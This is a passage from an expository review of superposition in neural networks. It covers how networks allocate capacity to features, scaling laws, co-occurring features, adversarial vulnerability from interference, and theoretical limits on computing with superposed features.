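When features are rarely active, the network keeps the third feature by giving the second less capacity, but it still drops the fourth. Among features that share dimensions, the most important can be at most (κ − 1)/2 times as important as the least important. This limit is 8.5 when features are active 10% of the time and about 90 when they are active 1% of the time. When κ is very large, these features get capacity in proportion to their importance.

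Models differ in when they ignore a feature, make it share dimensions with others or give it a dimension of its own. Scherlis and colleagues compared their squaring model with versions that used other activation functions and with the model of Elhage and colleagues, using six features in three or five dimensions. Every model produced all three outcomes under some conditions. But in the model of Elhage and colleagues, many features stayed at a capacity of almost exactly 1/2, or half a dimension each, because they formed opposite pairs. In the squaring model, all the features that shared dimensions overlapped in one large group, and their capacities changed smoothly with importance.

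Scherlis and colleagues prove that any arrangement using the full budget consists of groups at right angles to each other, and that within a group, capacity is proportional to squared length. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) derives a similar rule from the eigenvalues of *F*.

### Weak and strong superposition

Networks with the same width and training data can store very different numbers of features. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore controlled this number through weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Strong weight decay removed the directions of the rarer features. They also reversed weight decay, so that each step pushed every feature's direction towards length 1 and no feature could disappear.

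They used the same toy model with two changes. All features were equally important but were active at different rates, and active features had strengths between 0 and 2. One set of networks had 1,000 features and widths from 10 to 100, and another had 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024. In most experiments, an average of one feature was active at a time.

With weight decay, the networks stored roughly as many features as they had dimensions, mostly the most common ones. Liu, Liu and Gore call this weak superposition. Nearly all the loss comes from the dropped features. Their contribution equals the sum of their activity rates times 4/3, the average squared strength of an active feature.

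How quickly this loss falls with the width *d* depends on the data. If the feature of rank *r* has an activity rate proportional to 1/*r*^α, with α above 1, the loss is proportional to 1/*d*^(α−1). For α = 1.2, doubling the width lowers the loss by only 13%. The loss follows a power law only if the activity rates do. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) reports that, without superposition, how fast loss falls during training similarly depends on the data.

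With reversed weight decay, the networks stored every feature, a regime called strong superposition. The loss in this regime comes mainly from interference. Squared overlaps between features average about 1/*d*, where *d* is the network's width, and the loss is also roughly proportional to 1/*d*, so doubling the width roughly halves it. With 10,240 features, the fitted exponent on 1/*d* was 1.01 when activity rates fell exponentially with rank *r*, 1.0 when they fell as 1/*r*^1.2, and 0.89 when they fell linearly. At the same width, strong superposition gave a lower loss than weak superposition.

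The law changes when activity rates fall very steeply. Liu, Liu and Gore found that the exponent is then close to 2(α − 1), which exceeds 1 once α is above 1.5. They attribute this to the network storing some features better than others. About *d*²/2 of the most common features had directions longer than 1 and small overlaps with each other. The less common features had shorter directions and much larger overlaps. If these less common features cause most of the loss, the loss depends on their total activity rate, which is proportional to 1/*d*^(2(α−1)).

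The figure of *d*²/2 comes from geometry. At most *d*(*d* + 1)/2 directions can all overlap by the same absolute amount, the arrangement with the lowest coherence. The number of features with overlaps this small therefore grows quadratically with the width, not exponentially, and would be 50 for a width of 10 and 8.4 million for a width of 4,096. Liu, Liu and Gore did not solve the model mathematically and describe the rule for the exponent as an observation. When they repeated the experiment with widths from 50 to 150, where *d*²/2 exceeded the 1,000 features, the exponent for steep rates was lower than 2(α − 1).

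### Does loss fall as 1/width in language models?

Liu, Liu and Gore then looked for the same law in four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each vocabulary token as a feature. The last matrix of a language model has one row per token, and the model scores a token by taking the dot product of its row with the final activation vector. There were many more tokens than dimensions, yet every row had a length well above zero, so they concluded that the models are in strong superposition.

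The average squared overlap between rows was roughly proportional to 1/width, though the data were noisy. The models' prediction loss on four collections of text fitted a constant plus a term proportional to 1/width^*a*, with *a* = 0.91 ± 0.04. Published results for Chinchilla, a family of models that DeepMind trained to study the effects of size and data, imply an exponent of 0.88. Token frequencies fall roughly as 1/*r*, and the toy model predicts an exponent of 1 for such data.

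This close agreement is weaker evidence about stored features than it appears. Random directions have the same average squared overlap, and better packing can hardly lower it. The overlaps therefore show that the rows are well spread out, but not that interference between them causes the loss. The last matrix also has a row for every token by design, so its number of rows doesn't indicate how many features the model has learned to store in the residual stream.

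Another difficulty is that wider models are usually deeper too. Liu, Liu and Gore acknowledged that some of the loss must come from the layers that process the text, and that they did not know how this part depends on depth. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, proposed a formula with separate terms for each source:

loss = *A*/*T*^(1/3) + *B*/width + *C*/depth + constant,

where *T* measures the amount of training. They fitted it to Pythia and Chinchilla with the exponents fixed. For Pythia, they estimated the width and depth terms and the constant from only six models, and they call this evidence less conclusive than the evidence for the training term. Chinchilla has more models and a wider range of shapes, and supports the formula better. In a third family, Farseer, depth is exactly proportional to width, so no fit can separate the two terms.

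Even if the formula is right, width accounts for only a third of the reducible loss when a developer makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation. By the same formula, limited training accounts for half and depth for a sixth.

Liu and Gore also describe the more common view that loss follows a power law because the data does. On this view, models learn frequent features or skills first, and the exponent depends on how quickly frequency declines, much as in weak superposition. Liu and Gore suggest that both accounts may be right at different stages of training, with the data setting the exponent early on.

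Their formula implies that width and depth should grow in the same proportion as a model gets larger, but in one test the best depth grew faster than the best width, at least in small models. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, trained language models of 152 shapes, with up to 50 million parameters. In their fit, the best depth grew as the 0.46 power of the number of parameters, compared with a predicted 0.33, which implies that the best width grew only as about the 0.27 power. They used a single training recipe, and the formula is meant for large models, so the result is a reason for caution but does not refute the formula.

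### How well does the network store each feature?

Liu, Liu and Gore forced their networks to store every feature by reversing weight decay. Guo and colleagues studied when a network stores every feature because doing so lowers the loss. They trained the toy model with 10,000 equally important features, an average of 50 of which were active at a time. At first, all the features were active equally often.

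Narrow networks stored some features and dropped the rest, even though nothing in the data distinguished one feature from another. The vectors for stored features had a length of about 1, and those for dropped features had a length near 0. Wider networks dropped fewer features, and at a critical width the network stored them all. At every width, the network stored more features than it had dimensions.

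The critical width results from a simple trade-off. Dropping a feature causes the same error at any width, while storing it causes interference, which decreases as the network gets wider. Guo and colleagues show that the two costs become comparable at a width proportional to

*k* ln(*N*/*k*),

which is about 265 for 50 active features out of 10,000. The constant of proportionality is of order one and depends on how much feature strengths vary. This is the same growth as in compressed sensing, so the number of features that training keeps can still be exponential in the width if *k* stays fixed.

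Loss falls in proportion to 1/width only above the critical width. Below it, most of the loss comes from dropped features, and widening the network helps much less. Guo and colleagues cite Sarkar and Deka, who trained small models to imitate a larger language model. The loss of the narrow models levelled off, apparently because they had dropped features.

When activity rates were moderately unequal, the rarest features were the last to get directions, so the network had to be wider to store every feature. Common features got a larger share of the dimensions and had less interference. The total loss was lower than with equal rates.

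Liu, Liu and Gore had found that loss grows in proportion to the number of active features, *k*, but they tested averages only up to about 7.5. Guo and colleagues found instead that in the larger networks, above the critical width, loss grew roughly with the square of *k*. We would expect this from the interference formula, since doubling *k* doubles both the number of features to read and the squared interference on each.

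A network can thus store a feature and still represent it badly. Guo and colleagues derive an approximation for the error when every feature has a direction. With strengths spread evenly between 0 and 2, the error on a stored feature, as a fraction of the error from dropping it, is about

*k* ln(*N*/*k*) / (2*d*).

The table applies this to a million features in 4,096 dimensions.

| Active features *k* | Error compared with dropping the feature |
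|---|---|
| 37 | 5% |
| 100 | 11% |
| 500 | 46% |

The approximation assumes that *k* is much smaller than *d*, so the last row is only a rough guide. If we count features by the length of their directions, the network stores a million in all three cases. But with 500 active, storing a feature removes only about half the error that dropping it would cause.

For this reason, Shi and colleagues count features only after fixing the type of readout, the distribution of feature values and the error allowed. The error allowed can change the count completely. Suppose a feature counts as stored only if the readout explains at least 90% of its variance. With 37 features active, all one million features in this example pass, but with 100 active, none do, because the readout explains only about 89% of each feature's variance.

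## What if the active features are not a random set?

The limit of 37 active features, for a million features in 4,096 dimensions, assumes that each input activates a random set, but real inputs tend to activate related features together. A text that mentions the Beatles is likely to mention albums and guitars too, and unlikely to mention barometric pressure. This co-occurrence can make interference larger, smaller or even useful. An attacker could also choose the active features deliberately to make the network fail, which makes interference much worse.

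### Interference between features that occur together

Let *r* be the part of the activation vector that comes from every feature except feature *i*. The interference on feature *i* is the dot product of *w*ᵢ and *r*, and its average square is

*w*ᵢᵀ*Mw*ᵢ,

where *M* is the average of *rr*ᵀ over inputs. This *d*-by-*d* table is the second-moment matrix of *r*, and it describes how strongly *r* tends to point in each direction. If *k* features with random directions are active at strength 1, *r* has no favoured direction. *M* then has about *k*/*d* in each diagonal entry and about zero elsewhere, so the formula gives *k*/*d*, the estimate for random sets.

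In terms of individual features, the same quantity is

Σⱼ Σₗ (*w*ᵢ·*w*ⱼ)(*w*ᵢ·*w*ₗ) × (average of *z*ⱼ*z*ₗ),

where *j* and *l* run over all features except *i*. Overlaps now count in proportion to how often, and how strongly, the features are active.

Suppose two features overlap by 0.3 and have strength 1 when active. If only one is active, the readout for the other is 0.3, and a cut-off at one half removes it. If both are active, each readout is 1.3, a squared error of 0.09. For a pair that occurs together on 1% of inputs, the average squared error per feature is 0.0009. For a pair that occurs together on one input in a million, it is 0.00000009, which is 10,000 times less, yet the two pairs are equivalent in the packing argument.

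Co-occurrence also affects the readout of absent features. Suppose an absent feature overlaps by 0.3 with each of two others. Its readout never exceeds 0.3 if the other two are active on different inputs, but it reaches 0.6, which is above the cut-off, if they are active together. If one overlap were −0.3 instead, the two contributions would cancel when both features were active.

In *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, Costa and Tolooshams (2026) define a similar measure for pairs of features. This "effective interference" is the overlap between two features multiplied by the share of inputs on which both are active and by the average product of their strengths on those inputs. They trained sparse autoencoders with 16,384 directions, 40 of them active at a time, on activations from the language model Pythia-160M. During training, the overlap across all the directions rose,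 while effective interference fell from an early peak. The autoencoders were separating the directions that were active together and letting the others overlap.

When Costa and Tolooshams let the autoencoders read and write along different directions, many pairs of features that were often active together had positively overlapping write directions. But one feature's read direction was nearly perpendicular to the other's write direction, so the overlap hardly disturbed the readings. These results describe the autoencoders' features, and Pythia may arrange its features differently.

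### What co-occurrence cannot fix

Suppose a million features fall into 244 groups of about 4,096 each, and only features from the same group are ever active together. The network could give the features within each group perpendicular directions. The active features would not interfere with one another, even if hundreds were active.

The features in the other 243 groups would still pick up interference. If all the directions are spread as evenly as possible, the average squared reading over all *N* features is the squared length of the activation vector divided by *d*, whichever features are active. With 37 perpendicular features active at strength 1, this average is 37/4,096, the same as for a random set. The number of false readings therefore hardly changes unless the groups are specially arranged.

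Grouping would help more if a later layer first detected which group was active, for example from the topic of the text, and discarded the readings of the other groups. The network could also arrange features so that active ones interfere mostly negatively with absent ones, because a ReLU sets negative readings to zero.

### How toy networks arrange related features

Elhage and colleagues tested related features in their toy model. In a correlated set, all the features switched on and off together, although their strengths varied independently. In an anticorrelated set, at most one feature was active at a time.

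With two pairs of features in two dimensions, the networks placed the features of each pair at right angles when they were correlated and in opposite directions when they were anticorrelated. We would expect this from the second-moment formula, because the large overlaps go to features that are never active together. A larger network with two correlated sets of ten features in ten dimensions gave each set its own nearly perpendicular directions, like the 244 groups on a smaller scale.

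With three correlated pairs in two dimensions, the networks had no room to keep every pair at right angles. When the features were rare, the networks arranged all six in a hexagon, with the two features of each pair side by side. Positive overlap makes both readings too high, but because the two features always occurred together, pointing them in opposite directions would have made them cancel.

As the features became more common, the pairs began to merge. All six features had separate directions when each was active less than about 5% of the time. When each was active between about 25% and 50% of the time, each pair shared a single direction, which represented the sum of the two strengths but not their difference, so the network had directions for only three combinations of the six features. This is close to principal component analysis, which keeps the few directions along which data vary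 most.

### When interference helps

Interference is something to avoid in the arrangements so far, but it can also carry information. When two features often occur together, the presence of one is evidence for the other.

If two features always occur together at strength 1, a network could give them perpendicular directions of length 1, which uses two dimensions. It could also give both the same direction, with a squared length of 0.5, which uses only one. Each feature then contributes 0.5 to its own reading and 0.5 to the other's, so both readings are exactly 1, even though half of each is interference. This fails if one of the features ever occurs alone, because both readings would then be 0.5.

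In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect using real text. Their features were the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding common function words such as prepositions. Each feature was 1 if its word appeared in a block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and 0 otherwise. They trained the toy model on about 1.6 million blocks. The features co-occurred as words do in real text, and the list of features was known, unlike in a language model.

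The word "Beatles" illustrates the effect. When "Beatles" was the only word in the input, the network hardly reconstructed it. In real blocks, its reconstruction explained more than half of the word's variance. Related words raised the output for "Beatles", and in 81% of the test blocks containing the word, the reconstruction was better than for the word alone. When related words appeared without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU kept the false output low.

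"Christmas" was common enough to have a longer direction of its own, but its reading was still only about 0.2 when it appeared alone. Words such as "December" supplied much of the rest. The network therefore reconstructs "Christmas" poorly when the other words in a text do not suggest it, and the reading may be too weak to use.

### Weight decay, clusters and circles

Weight decay pushes a network further toward this kind of sharing. If a network stores each feature separately and uses a ReLU to remove interference, every direction needs a length of about 1, so the squared lengths add up to about *N*. A network that keeps only the *d* main directions of variation in the data needs a total of *d*. For 10,000 words in 200 dimensions, this reduces the total from about 10,000 to 200, but the readings are accurate only if the words' occurrences vary mainly along 200 directions.

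In networks with 200 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues found that related words formed clusters, such as sports, proper names and sciences. Widening the network to 800 dimensions weakened the clusters, and adding weight decay brought them back. Liu, Liu and Gore had found that weight decay removed the directions of rare features, but the features they studied were independent and so could not share directions in this way.

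The months of the year formed a circle, because January occurs more often with December and February than with August. Prieto and colleagues also trained a purely linear readout on the months, and it explained 98% of their variance even though no two of their directions were perpendicular. The limit on linear readouts is *d*/*N* only for uncorrelated features of equal variance, so this result does not contradict it.

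In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear readout could explain at least half the variance of only the 522 most frequent words. Another 4,073 words reached that level only with a nonlinear readout, and neither readout reached it for the remaining 5,405. Sharing between correlated features therefore added to the storage that sparse activity and a ReLU provide, but did not replace it.

These results differ from those of the toy networks that placed correlated features at right angles, partly because the arrangement depends on how many dimensions are available. Prieto and colleagues trained networks on 12 artificial features whose co-occurrence followed a cycle, like the months. With fewer than six dimensions, the networks arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, and with 12, every feature had its own perpendicular direction.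 The data also differed, because in the experiments of Elhage and colleagues, the strengths of the features within a pair varied independently.

Clusters and circles are not reliable evidence that a network has stored the features in them. Words lay in the right clusters even when the network explained less than 30% of their variance. The network had learned which words they tend to occur with, but could not tell them apart from their neighbours well.

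A circle or a map can also arise when nothing in the data is correlated. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to compare the positions of 1,000 American cities, and its vectors for the cities formed a map. The map depended on each city's two coordinates. When they kept only the subspace for those coordinates, accuracy fell only from 98% to 93%. Counting the cities as 1,000 features would greatly overstate what the network needs to store for this task.

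Prieto and colleagues found similar clusters and circles with a second collection of text and in a small transformer. But they had trained the transformer to list the words it had seen so far, which is much the same task as reconstructing a bag of words. Whether ordinary language models use helpful interference to the same extent is still an open question.

### Eight chosen features

An attacker who chooses the active features can make an absent feature read as present with far fewer of them than a random set would need. Suppose there are a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, and the target is one absent feature. Its overlaps with the others are typically about 1/64, or 0.016, but the largest is about 0.076. The attacker activates the features with the largest positive overlaps. Seven of them raise the target's reading to about 0.497 on average, and eight raise it to about 0.56,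 which is above the cut-off.

By contrast, 37 random active features cause an average of only 0.07 false readings across all the absent features. Eight random features have about a 6 in 10³⁰ chance of pushing a given target above one half. The attack is possible because there are about 2.5 × 10⁴³ sets of eight features, and on average about 10¹⁴ of them would work against any one target. A random input will almost never contain such a set, but someone who knows the directions can find one immediately.

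Extra width helps less when an attacker chooses the active features than when they are a random set. Doubling the width to 8,192 doubles the random-set limit from 37 to 74, but raises the number of chosen features needed to activate the target only from 8 to 11.

Coherence limits what an attacker can achieve, because *k* active features at strength 1 cannot raise an absent feature's reading above *k* times the coherence. At the lowest coherence the Welch bound permits for a million directions, 0.0156, an attacker would need at least 33 features instead of eight. Similar packing raised the limit for random active sets only from 37 to about 41, so good packing helps much more against the worst case than in everyday reading.

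### Small changes to many features

An attacker who can change every feature a little doesn't need to switch any of them fully on. Adversarial examples work this way. They are inputs with small changes that people may not notice but that make a network give a wrong answer. Elhage and colleagues suggested that superposition could be one cause of this vulnerability.

In the toy model, the network's reading of a feature depends on that feature with weight 1 and on every other feature with a weight equal to the overlap. The most effective small change therefore raises or lowers every feature in proportion to its weight. If *N* directions of length 1 are spread evenly, the squared weights add up to *N*/*d*. A change of length *δ* to the list of features can then move the reading, before the bias and the ReLU, by up to

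*δ*√(*N*/*d*).

Without superposition, a change of overall size *δ* to the features could move the reading by at most *δ*. With a million features superposed in 4,096 dimensions, the same change could move it 15.6 times as far. An attacker could then raise a reading by one half by changing each of the other features by about 0.00003. In a real network, an attacker cannot adjust every feature separately, and earlier layers would probably remove changes this small. The calculation shows how interference can accumulate but does not estimate the size of the effect in practice.

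Elhage and colleagues attacked their toy networks with changes to the input that were a tenth as long as an average input. Networks that stored more features per dimension were more vulnerable, some over three times as much as a network without superposition. Training on attacked inputs reduced superposition, but eliminating it took attacks 80% as long as an input.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) repeated the experiment with 100 features in 20 dimensions and a more conventional attack, which follows the gradient of the error. They trained 30 networks with activity rates from 100% down to 10%. Vulnerability again rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a dip where the features formed opposite pairs. They could not explain the dip, but suggested some arrangements are easier to attack than others with the same number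 of features.

Changing the activity rate changes the test inputs as well as the amount of superposition, which makes the networks harder to compare. Gorton and Lewis therefore also trained networks on attacked inputs while keeping the activity rates the same. These networks were less vulnerable and stored fewer features per dimension. In one example they examined closely, the average overlap was about twice as large in the ordinary network as in the one trained on attacked inputs.

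### Attacks that follow the overlaps

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested whether attacks use the particular overlaps between a network's features. They gave small networks evidence for several classes, which the networks had to pass through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. The correct answer was the class with the most evidence. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer without changing the correct one.

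The theory predicts the best way to change an input so that a network chooses class B instead of class A. In the predicted attack, the evidence for each class changes in proportion to the overlap between that class's direction and the difference between the directions of B and A. Stevinson and colleagues compared this prediction with attacks from a standard gradient method. The cosine similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, against about 0 for random changes.

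They also varied the number of classes while keeping the width fixed. The table shows the networks' accuracy under attack.

| Width | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

In a separate test with as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

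Co-occurrence in the training data affected whether an attack on one network also worked on another. When the inputs were uncorrelated, networks with different random starting points arranged the classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When inputs came in correlated pairs, 33% transferred. When the correlations followed a cycle through all the classes, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. So the co-occurrence that lets a network share dimensions efficiently can also make its weaknesses predictable.

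### How much do real adversarial examples owe to superposition?

The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer just before the output of a vision transformer that sorted images into ten classes. They measured how each attack changed the scores of the eight classes other than its source and target, and compared these changes with those predicted from the overlaps. The correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions, too few to represent ten classes without overlap, but only 0.16 when it had ten.

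But giving the classes enough dimensions did not make the classifier robust. In one set of runs, widening the layer from two to ten dimensions raised accuracy on ordinary images from about 58% to 89%, but accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Superposition among the classes in that layer was clearly not the main weakness. Earlier layers may have had other features in superposition, or the cause may have been something else. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, but not necessary.

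Gorton and Lewis compared an ordinary image classifier, ResNet18, with versions trained to resist adversarial attacks. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the resistant networks' activations more accurately with the same number of active features, which Gorton and Lewis took as a sign of less superposition. They also found that a strong attack raised the average number of active autoencoder features in the last stage from 126 to 351, while a weaker, single-step attack barely changed it. The increase may occur because attacks activate many interfering features, but an autoencoder might also activate more features when its inputs are unlike those it was trained on.

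Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that training against attacks does not always reduce superposition. They estimated the number of features a network uses from how evenly activity is spread over the features of a sparse autoencoder. As networks became more robust, this number could rise in large networks on simple tasks, but it fell on harder tasks or in smaller networks. The measure depends on how evenly a network uses its features as well as on how many it has, so the result may not contradict a fall in the number of directions. It still counts against a simple rule that more superposition means more vulnerability.

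Other explanations of why adversarial attacks work do not need superposition. Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2015 that because an image has so many pixels, tiny changes to them can add up to a large change in the output of any model that is close to linear. Others point to the shape of the boundaries between classes or to general properties of high-dimensional space. Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that classifiers rely on patterns that predict the correct class but that a small change to the image can reverse. They trained networks on attacked images labeled with the classes the attacks had aimed for. These labels looked wrong to people, but the networks still classified ordinary images correctly. Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition could explain this result too, if the attacks contain interfering combinations of useful features.

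The two accounts may be compatible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) argues that training a network against attacks makes it drop fragile patterns, which leaves fewer features to store and so less superposition. The dropped features had more interference on average than those the network kept. If this is right, a fall in superposition after such training does not show that superposition caused the original vulnerability. Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to say how much of the vulnerability superposition explains in practice.

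### Is the packing count still a ceiling?

For natural inputs, a network could store more features than the packing count for a given tolerance allows. The count rules out every overlap above the tolerance, including overlaps between features that never occur together and overlaps that improve the readings. A network could also use far fewer directions than there are features in the data, because strongly correlated features may merge. The outcome depends on which features occur together, not just on the network's width.

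For chosen inputs, the packing count becomes much more relevant. With a tolerance of 1/(2*k*), which protects against every set of *k* active features, Kainen and Kůrková's formula guarantees room for about

exp(*d*/(8*k*²))

features, compared with exp(*d*/(8*k*)) for random active sets. At a width of 4,096 with eight active features, the random-set formula allows about 6 × 10²⁷ features. The formula for every set guarantees only about 3,000, which is fewer than the 4,096 perpendicular axes. Better arrangements can beat that guarantee, but the theorem of Garg and colleagues on linear readouts shows that they cannot escape the steep dependence on *k*. The exponent can exceed *d*/*k*² by at most a factor proportional to log *k*.

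## How many features can a network compute with?

To use a feature, a network needs weights as well as a direction in the activation vector. Some weights detect the feature and write its direction, and others in later layers read that direction and act on it. Most features are absent on any given input, but their weights still count toward the network's fixed total. In the constructions and proofs below, this limits the number of features to roughly the square of the width, no matter how many directions fit in the activation space.

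### Looking things up in a matrix

The simplest computation turns one feature into another. For example, a layer might write "Paris" whenever it reads "capital of France". Suppose the layer is a single *d*-by-*d* matrix that has to store *M* such pairs. Pair *i* has a key *a*ᵢ, which the layer reads, and a value *b*ᵢ, which it writes. Both are random directions of length 1. A standard way to store the pairs is to add up their outer products:

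*W* = *b*₁*a*₁ᵀ + *b*₂*a*₂ᵀ + … + *b*ₘ*a*ₘᵀ, with *m* = *M*.

Each term multiplies its value by the dot product of its key and the incoming vector. If the incoming vector is *a*₁, the output is *b*₁ plus a small amount of every other value, in proportion to how much that value's key overlaps with *a*₁.

To find out which value the matrix returned, we take the dot product of the output with every possible value and pick the highest score. The correct value scores about 1. Each of the other pairs adds noise equal to the overlap of two keys times the overlap of two values. Both overlaps are typically 1/√*d*, so their product has a variance of 1/*d*², and with *M* pairs the noise on each score has a variance of about *M*/*d*². The largest of *M* noisy scores is about √(2 ln *M*) standard deviations above zero, which stays below 1 as long as *M* is less than

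*d*²/(2 ln *M*).

At a width of 4,096, this is about 630,000 pairs. By the packing argument, 6 × 10¹⁷ directions can fit at this width with overlaps of at most 0.2, but the extra keys are of no use because the matrix reaches its capacity long before they run out.

Although only one key is active here, all *M* pairs contribute noise, because their outer products remain in the matrix regardless of the input. This noise has a different source from the interference between active features, which depends on how many features are active and hardly at all on how many the network stores.

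The matrix is already unreliable at 630,000 pairs, because the correct score is noisy too and is the highest in only about two-thirds of lookups. For every lookup to succeed, *M* has to stay below about *d*²/(8 ln *M*).

| Width *d* | Weights | Pairs, two in three lookups correct | Pairs, all lookups correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 590,000 | 29,000 | 8,200 |
| 4,096 | 17 million | 630,000 | 174,000 |
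| 12,288 | 151 million | 4.9 million | 1.3 million |

Letting directions overlap still helps a great deal. A matrix of width 4,096 could store only 4,096 pairs with perpendicular keys, about a fortieth as many as with random keys.

Identifying one of *M* values takes log₂ *M* bits, so the matrix stores *M* log₂ *M* bits in total. At the limit where all lookups succeed, the total is 0.18*d*² bits, or 0.18 bits per weight. An activation vector read with a cut-off also held 0.18 bits per dimension.

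### Facts in a transformer

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) prove in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that this matrix can store a number of pairs proportional to *d*², apart from logarithmic factors. They also trained such matrices, adding pairs until accuracy fell below 99%, and the number they could store grew as predicted. The proof requires every key to have a different value. If many keys share values, a purely linear memory may hold as few as *d* pairs.

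A layer of neurons between two matrices can also serve as the memory. With *h* neurons, it stores a number of pairs roughly proportional to *hd*, and so again to the number of weights. In the proof, the neurons raise the overlap between keys to a power. Squaring, for example, reduces a typical overlap of 1/64 to 1/4,096 but leaves the matching key's overlap at 1. This greatly reduces the noise, but the layer needs enough neurons to compute the powers accurately.

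Nichani and colleagues then applied these memories to a task resembling factual recall. The input contains a subject, such as George Washington, and a relation, such as birth year, among irrelevant tokens, and the model has to give the answer. They prove that a one-layer transformer can answer every question if either its attention (the part that moves information between tokens) or its neurons have roughly as many weights as there are facts, so it can store the facts in either place. They also prove lower limits on the number of weights needed, which match these results apart from logarithmic factors.

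### Computing every AND at once

Besides looking up stored facts, networks have to combine features, for example to detect that a text is both in French and about law. Computation in superposition means doing this for more features than there are neurons.

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), Hänni, Mendel and colleagues study a task they call Universal AND. Each input feature is either on or off, with at most a fixed number on at a time, and the network has to compute the AND of every pair. With 1,000 features, there are 499,500 pairs. The obvious method gives each pair its own neuron, which adds the two features, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it outputs 1 only if both are on.

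Their method needs far fewer neurons. It connects each neuron to a random subset of the features and again uses a bias of −1, so the neuron stays at zero unless at least two features in its subset are on. We read the AND of features 1 and 2 by averaging the neurons connected to both.

Suppose there are 10,000 neurons and each feature connects to a random 5% of them. Each feature then reaches about 500 neurons, and each pair of features shares about 25. If features 1 and 2 are on, all 25 of their shared neurons output 1, so their average output is 1. If features 1 and 3 are on instead, only about one of those 25 neurons also connects to feature 3 and responds, so the average is around 0.05. A cut-off easily separates the two cases, so 10,000 neurons can replace 499,500. If the number of active features is fixed, the number of neurons needed grows only as a power of the logarithm of the total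 number of features.

This is not exponential capacity for computation, for two reasons. First, every input feature in this version has its own axis, so the input vector has as many dimensions as there are features. Second, a network that computes every AND does not have to record which ones matter, and Hänni and colleagues prove that a layer with random weights can compute them all. A later layer has to pick out the ANDs it needs and act on them, and that takes weights. This is also why Hänni and colleagues warn that a probe may find a feature that the network never uses.

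The network must be much wider when the input features are themselves in superposition. Computing every pairwise AND of *N* such features in one layer requires a width of roughly √*N*, according to the paper's main theorem. The abstract gives *N*^(2/3), which is the paper's rate for networks with many layers.

### Keeping errors under control across layers

A feature that a cut-off reads perfectly may still be useless for further computation. Hänni and colleagues give the example of a point in a square centred on zero, where one feature is on when the point is right of centre and the other is on when it is above centre. A cut-off reads either feature without error. But points on either side of the centre line can be arbitrarily close together, and a layer with finite weights cannot move them far apart. So no single layer can compute the AND of these features in a form that a cut-off reads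 perfectly.

For this reason, Hänni and colleagues require the value read out for each feature to be within a small error of 0 or 1 on every input. The error must also stay small from layer to layer, but each layer passes its noise to the next, so the noise could grow exponentially with depth.

They solve this by inserting a correction layer after every layer that computes ANDs. This layer reads each feature and rewrites it on a random set of neurons, about √*d* of them when few features are active. It then rounds each neuron's value to the nearest whole number, using several ReLUs to form a staircase function. Rounding removes the noise on a neuron if that noise is below one third.

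This step limits the number of features. With *N* features on random sets of √*d* neurons, each neuron receives readings of about *N*/√*d* features. Each reading has an error of about 1/√*d* with a random sign, so the noise on the neuron is about

√(*N*/√*d*) × 1/√*d* = √(*N*/*d*^1.5).

The noise stays small only if *N* is below about *d*^1.5, which is 262,000 at a width of 4,096. The real figure would be lower, because the proof ignores logarithmic factors that can be large at realistic sizes. A network that alternates AND layers with correction layers can emulate a logical circuit with about *d*^1.5 gates per layer on all but a negligible fraction of inputs, even when the circuit has a great many layers. This requires that few gates are on at any stage.

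Hänni and colleagues cite weak evidence that real models correct errors. In the smallest GPT-2, small changes to an activation vector often barely affect the output, as if later layers rounded them away.

### A limit from counting

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves that, for a broad class of tasks, no network can compute with exponentially many features. One of these tasks is to permute *N* features, so that each input feature switches on a different output feature.

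There are *N*! permutations of *N* features, and a network needs different weights for each. The weights must therefore contain at least log₂ *N*! bits, or about 18.5 million bits for a million features. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, so at one bit per weight it could not permute a million features. The same argument applies to computing a chosen list of *N* ANDs. It does not depend on the activation function, the wiring or the way the network represents its features, and Adler and Shavit extend it to networks that make mistakes on some inputs.

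If each weight stores a fixed number of bits, a layer with *n* neurons can compute at most about *n*²/log *n* features. Representing *N* features can take as few as log *N* dimensions, up to a constant factor. Adler and Shavit call this an exponential gap between representing and computing features.

They also construct networks that come close to the limit, with the inputs, neurons and outputs all in superposition. Computing *N* chosen ANDs takes a width of about √*N* log *N*, so *N* can grow almost as the square of the width, faster than the *d*^1.5 of Hänni and colleagues. The main step gives each AND its own random set of neurons, and both of its input features send signals to that set. A bias of −1 leaves a neuron on only if it receives both signals. The network then averages over the set, packs the result back into superposition and uses a cut-off to remove the noise. The output is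 exact, so errors do not build up over many such steps.

This works well when each input is used in few ANDs. An input used in many would write to so many neurons that it would interfere with the other inputs, so Adler and Shavit treat heavily used inputs separately.

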